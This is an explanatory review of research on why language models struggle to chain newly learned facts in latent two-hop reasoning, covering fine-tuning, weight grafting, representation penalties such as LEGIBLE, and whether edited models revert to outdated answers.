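A model can fail to use a new fact in a chain even when no older version conflicts with it. In Balesni, Korbak and Evans's *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), models learned pairs of facts that had no older version, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then had to say where Russ's spouse was born.

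The training data included 450 such chains with worked two-hop questions, to teach the models the task. For another 243 chains, the models saw only the single facts, each in 30 wordings. Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o all learned the single facts and could usually combine them when they wrote out the steps. Without written steps, they did no better than chance on those 243 chains. In the two models where this could be measured, the correct city was no more probable than a random city from the test set.

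The model may store some facts in the wrong order, with the marriage in later layers than the birthplace, but this can't explain a complete failure because about half the pairs should end up in the right order by chance. Balesni and colleagues also forced the right order by training the first facts into layers 0 to 12 and the second facts into layers 12 to 24, and the models still failed.

One of the two changes that helped was putting both facts in the same training document. This gave accuracy above zero, but Balesni and colleagues point out that the model can then learn a shortcut directly from Russ to Showing.

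The researchers also changed the second fact to a real one. They taught Llama 3 8B that fictional people had favourite programming languages, workplaces and so on, then asked about real properties of those things, such as who created the language. Without writing out intermediate steps, the model answered about 20 per cent of these questions correctly, compared with about 65 per cent when asked for the second fact alone. No document can have linked the fictional person to the answer, so the researchers treat this as definitive evidence of latent two-hop reasoning.

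The effect may be smaller than it looks, because some properties are easy to guess and only the improvement over guessing can come from chaining. When Shi later ran a version of this test, Llama-3-8B got 8 per cent of the questions right before learning anything about the fictional people and 17 per cent after. Qwen2.5-7B went from 9 to 11 per cent.

### Output and input

Balesni and colleagues offer a speculative explanation. When a model learns that Russ is married to Hay, "Hay" is an output, and training shapes the model's vector to make that word likely. To find Hay's birthplace, the model must use Hay as an input, in a form that works for looking up another fact. A vector that makes the name likely may be useless for that lookup. Written steps avoid the problem because the model prints "Hay" and then processes the word as ordinary input.

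Small models trained from scratch allow a cleaner test because the researchers control all the training data. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 made-up entities and on 273,600 two-hop chains. They kept 5 per cent of the facts out of all the chains to test whether the model could use those facts in new chains.

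After long training, the model could use an unpractised fact as the first step in a chain if the second step was a practised fact. When the second step was unpractised, accuracy stayed near chance, whatever the first step was.

The researchers then took the bridge entity's vector at layer 5 from a single-fact prompt and put it into a two-hop question that reached the same entity by another route. Late in training, the model still answered correctly, even when the vector came from a fact that had never appeared in a chain during training. So a bridge entity that the model retrieves as an answer can serve as input to a second lookup, which contradicts the simplest form of Balesni and colleagues' hypothesis.

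Zhang, Wang and colleagues trace the failure to the second lookup. When the prompt names the subject of a fact, the lower layers find the answer and the upper layers only turn it into a word. In a chain, the upper layers have to do the second lookup, and they had learned to do this only for facts that appeared as second steps in training.

A mismatch in how the model represents the bridge entity still contributes to the failure. In the ordinary model, the entity's vector at layer 5 had a cosine similarity of about zero to its vector at layer 1 when the prompt named it. The researchers then made the upper half of the network reuse the lower half's weights, which pushes both vectors into the same form. The similarity rose to 0.81, and accuracy with an unpractised second fact rose from near chance to 97 per cent (84 per cent if both facts were unpractised). The upper layers could now handle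 the bridge entity like an ordinary input and use the facts stored for such inputs.

This fits Balesni and colleagues' results fairly well. Their fictional second facts had never appeared as the second step of a chain, while facts about real programming languages probably had, somewhere in the original training text.

Using more natural language, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) also found in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* that practice at combining facts matters. They trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. For some people, the training data also contained statements that combined two facts. With the best mix of formats, the model correctly answered 76 per cent of two-hop questions about these people but 1 per cent of those about the rest. It still recalled 82 per cent of single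 facts about the rest.

Their study can't separate the two steps because friends and enemies always came from the same group, so an unpractised person's friend was unpractised too. The 76 per cent may also not come from chaining, since statements that left out the bridge entity produced nearly all the gain. If those statements gave the final answer, the model could have memorised it. Karmim and colleagues suspect that their models learned associations for particular people rather than a general way of combining facts.

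Shi ran the most direct test of the output hypothesis, using ordinary pretrained models. While fine-tuning them on a new fact, Shi pulled the vector at the bridge description towards various targets and measured accuracy on two-hop questions. Using the output vector for the entity's name, which makes the model output that name, gave 22 to 23 per cent accuracy across three models. Using the input vector, which the model starts from when the name appears in a prompt, gave 25 to 27 per cent. Only a vector taken from the middle of the network while the model processed a sentence about the entity worked well, giving 62 to 71 per cent.

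The next lookup requires the form that the entity takes in the middle layers. The raw input form doesn't support it, and Balesni and colleagues seem to be right that a vector suited to outputting a name doesn't either.

### What this predicts for a changing fact

None of the two-hop studies that trained models from scratch replaced an old value with a new one, so applying their results to changing facts is an inference. Suppose a model that has learned a great deal about Merkel trains on the news that Friedrich Merz is chancellor. The new fact is the first step of the chain, and Zhang, Wang and colleagues' results suggest that a new fact is easier to use there than in the second step. Whether the model can name the chancellor's spouse should depend more on the second fact, who Merz is married to, and on whether the model has ever had to use that fact without seeing his name.

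Merkel's long tenure gave models plenty of such practice, in articles that mentioned "the chancellor's husband" or "the chancellor's doctorate". A successor who was little known before taking office appears in few facts and fewer chains. The model could then learn to name the successor when asked directly but be unable to go from there to the spouse. The route from "German chancellor" through Merkel to Joachim Sauer would still be in the weights, along with any shortcut. A model could therefore say that Merz is chancellor and still go through Merkel in multi-step recall.

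Experiments support only the first half of this prediction. Russ had no earlier spouse, so a model that failed to chain through Hay had no outdated answer to give.

This prediction can be tested because some successors were better known than others before taking office. Merz had led Germany's main opposition party for three years, so multi-step answers that depend on him should update soon after the direct answer does. For an obscure successor, the delay should be longer. If outdated multi-step answers are equally common for both, lack of practice is probably not the cause.

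### Where a retrained model finds the new fact

Whether a newly learned fact can start a chain also depends on where the model retrieves it. In a write-up of work with David Reber, Sean Richardson and Ari Holtzman, Nief introduces this problem with the example of asking "Who's the pope?" after a papal election. Their method, dynamic weight grafting, runs a model's fine-tuned weights at some token positions and its original weights at the others.

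Unlike activation patching, grafting can show whether the model retrieved a fact at a given position or just passed it along, because it keeps the existing vector and changes only what the model does with it next.

The researchers fine-tuned four models with 1 to 2.8 billion parameters to learn which actors had starred together in films, then asked the models for an actor's co-star. They found two routes to the new fact. In "enrichment", the fine-tuned weights add the co-star to the vector at the first actor's name, and the original weights can then extract it. In "recall", the fine-tuned weights retrieve the co-star at the last token, even though the vector at the name contains nothing new.

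Using fine-tuned weights at both places recovered nearly all of the fine-tuned model's performance, while using them everywhere else recovered almost none. The recall route depended mainly on the MLPs in the final layers and on the attention output matrix. Both routes still worked, but less well, with Wikipedia articles about films released after the model.

These are single facts, and learning about a new film doesn't replace an older one. Still, the two routes should affect multi-step recall differently. The answer to "In which country was the pope born?" was Argentina under Francis and has been the United States since Leo XIV's election in May 2025. If fine-tuning enriches the vector at "pope" with Leo, later layers can look up his birthplace. If the model recalls Leo only in the final layers at the last token, it can name him, but too late to look up where he was born. A model that relied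 mostly on this late recall would answer "Leo XIV" when asked who the pope is and might still answer "Argentina" when asked where the pope was born.

Grafting could test this by using the fine-tuned weights only at "pope". If that changed the two-hop answer from "Argentina" to "United States", the updated pope would be available early enough to start the chain. If the direct answer needed the fine-tuned weights only at the last token, but using them there left the two-hop answer at "Argentina", the model could state the new fact but not use it to reach the second answer.

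### Training for use in chains

If ordinary fine-tuning often leaves a model unable to use a new fact, the training could include practice using it. In *Edit Knowledge, Not Just Facts via Multi-Step Reasoning over Background Stories*, Gao, Kujanpää and colleagues (2026) start with a short story that explains the change and connects it to older facts. The model then generates questions that require the new fact as an intermediate step. If Robert Sterling is the new head of McDonald's, one such question is about the slogan of the company he leads.

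A copy of the model with access to the story, the teacher, answers these questions. The student, which usually doesn't have the story, learns to match the teacher's probabilities by minimising

KL( p_teacher(r | c, q) ‖ p_student(r | q) )

where q is the question, c the story, r the response, and KL a measure of how far the second set of probabilities departs from the first.

Their FictBio test uses realistic changes to offices, chief executives and headquarters, with fictional people as the new office-holders so that the models can't already know them. Qwen3-32B answered without written steps. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

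| Training | Multi-hop questions | Questions needing two or three new facts |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 86.5 | 36.5 |
| Teacher and student, single-fact questions | 88.7 | 62.5 |
| Teacher and student, multi-hop questions | 93.8 | 71.9 |

Training on multi-hop questions helped most where the model had to combine several new facts. But plain fine-tuning scored 86.5 per cent, which is surprisingly high given its poor results in other studies. Many of the questions may have the new fact as their last step, not an intermediate one, as in "Who heads the government of the country where this car maker is based?" In Shi's tests, smaller models given plain fine-tuning answered 81 to 89 per cent of two-hop questions correctly when the answer was the newly learned value, but about 30 per cent when that value was the bridge entity. A high score on questions that end in the new fact therefore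 doesn't show that a model can use a new office-holder as an intermediate step.

Gao and colleagues measure how well a model recalls the new facts, answers multi-hop questions and preserves neighbouring facts. They do not count outdated answers separately.

Shi's own method, LEGIBLE, needs no multi-hop questions. It adds a penalty during fine-tuning:

penalty = ‖h(d) − e‖² / ‖e‖²

Here d is a description of the bridge entity, such as "the country of citizenship of Yulia Lipnitskaya", and h(d) is the vector at its last token in the model being trained. The target e is the original model's vector for Latvia at the same layer, taken from the neutral sentence that Shi also used for the swaps. A second penalty limits changes to the vectors for other people's countries.

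With LEGIBLE, the three models answered 71, 62 and 63 per cent of two-hop questions through the new entity, compared with about 30 per cent after plain fine-tuning. All three scores were higher than the original models' 51 to 54 per cent on the same chains with their original facts. On Shi's version of Balesni and colleagues' test, LEGIBLE raised Llama-3-8B's score from 17 to 49 per cent.

### Did the models revert?

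Shi also measured something close to the version inside the model. For each two-hop question, Shi checked whether the vector at the bridge description was nearer to the original model's vector for the new entity or to the one for the old. These are the results for Qwen2.5-7B at layer 24, where the model finishes using the bridge entity:

| Training | Nearer to the new entity (%) | Updated answer (%) |
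|---|---|---|
| None | 23 | – |
| Plain fine-tuning | 37 | 30 |
| CaKE | 38 | 27 |
| Fine-tuning with a penalty for not predicting the entity's name | 49 | 29 |
| AlphaEdit | 71 | 53 |
| LEGIBLE | 100 | 71 |

After plain fine-tuning, the bridge vector was still nearer to the old entity in 63 per cent of the questions, although the model recalled nearly all the new facts when asked directly. This is the best evidence so far that a model can state the new fact but still use the old one in multi-step recall. Across all three models, methods that either didn't target the bridge vector directly or trained it only to predict the name got 36 to 45 per cent of questions right when the vector was nearer to the new entity in most of the relevant layers. Otherwise, they got 14 to 24 per cent right.

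However, a vector can be nearer to the old entity than to the new one without representing the old entity well. Before any training, the vector was nearer to the new entity in 23 per cent of questions, even though there was no reason for the model to represent that entity. Fine-tuning also moved the vector slightly further from the new entity on average, from a relative distance of 0.70 to 0.79. Some vectors may have drifted away from both entities.

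The models' wrong answers support the same conclusion. Shi gives six examples with twelve wrong answers from models updated with plain fine-tuning or CaKE. Three follow from the old fact, such as "Rome" for the capital of gelato's country of origin after the models had learned that gelato came from Portugal. Four give the new bridge entity itself, such as "Latvia" where the answer should have been a language. The other five fit neither version of the fact. Shi attributes one of these, "Italy" for the home country of Hannibal Lecter's creator, to the old fact, but the real creator, Thomas Harris, is American.

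Shi doesn't report how often the models reverted to the old answer, and twelve selected answers aren't enough to estimate it. In 25 to 56 per cent of the errors across the full test, the model named the new bridge entity, as He and colleagues' edited models often did. A stricter score rejects any reply that names the old answer or the bridge entity, or that doesn't give the right answer in the first clause. Under this score, plain fine-tuning of Qwen2.5-7B falls from 30 to 15 per cent, and LEGIBLE falls from 71 to 50 per cent. The score doesn't separate these reasons for rejection, so the number of outdated answers remains unknown.

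The training was also unlike the way a model would normally learn about a new chancellor. Plain fine-tuning made 40 passes over seven sentences about one invented change. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered only 42 per cent of the similar questions it had got right before, such as those about other people's citizenship. Some of its wrong multi-step answers may therefore have little to do with either the old or the new fact. Measuring how often a model reverts to the old fact after a real change would require gentler training on ordinary news, and a separate count of the answers that follow from the previous office-holder.
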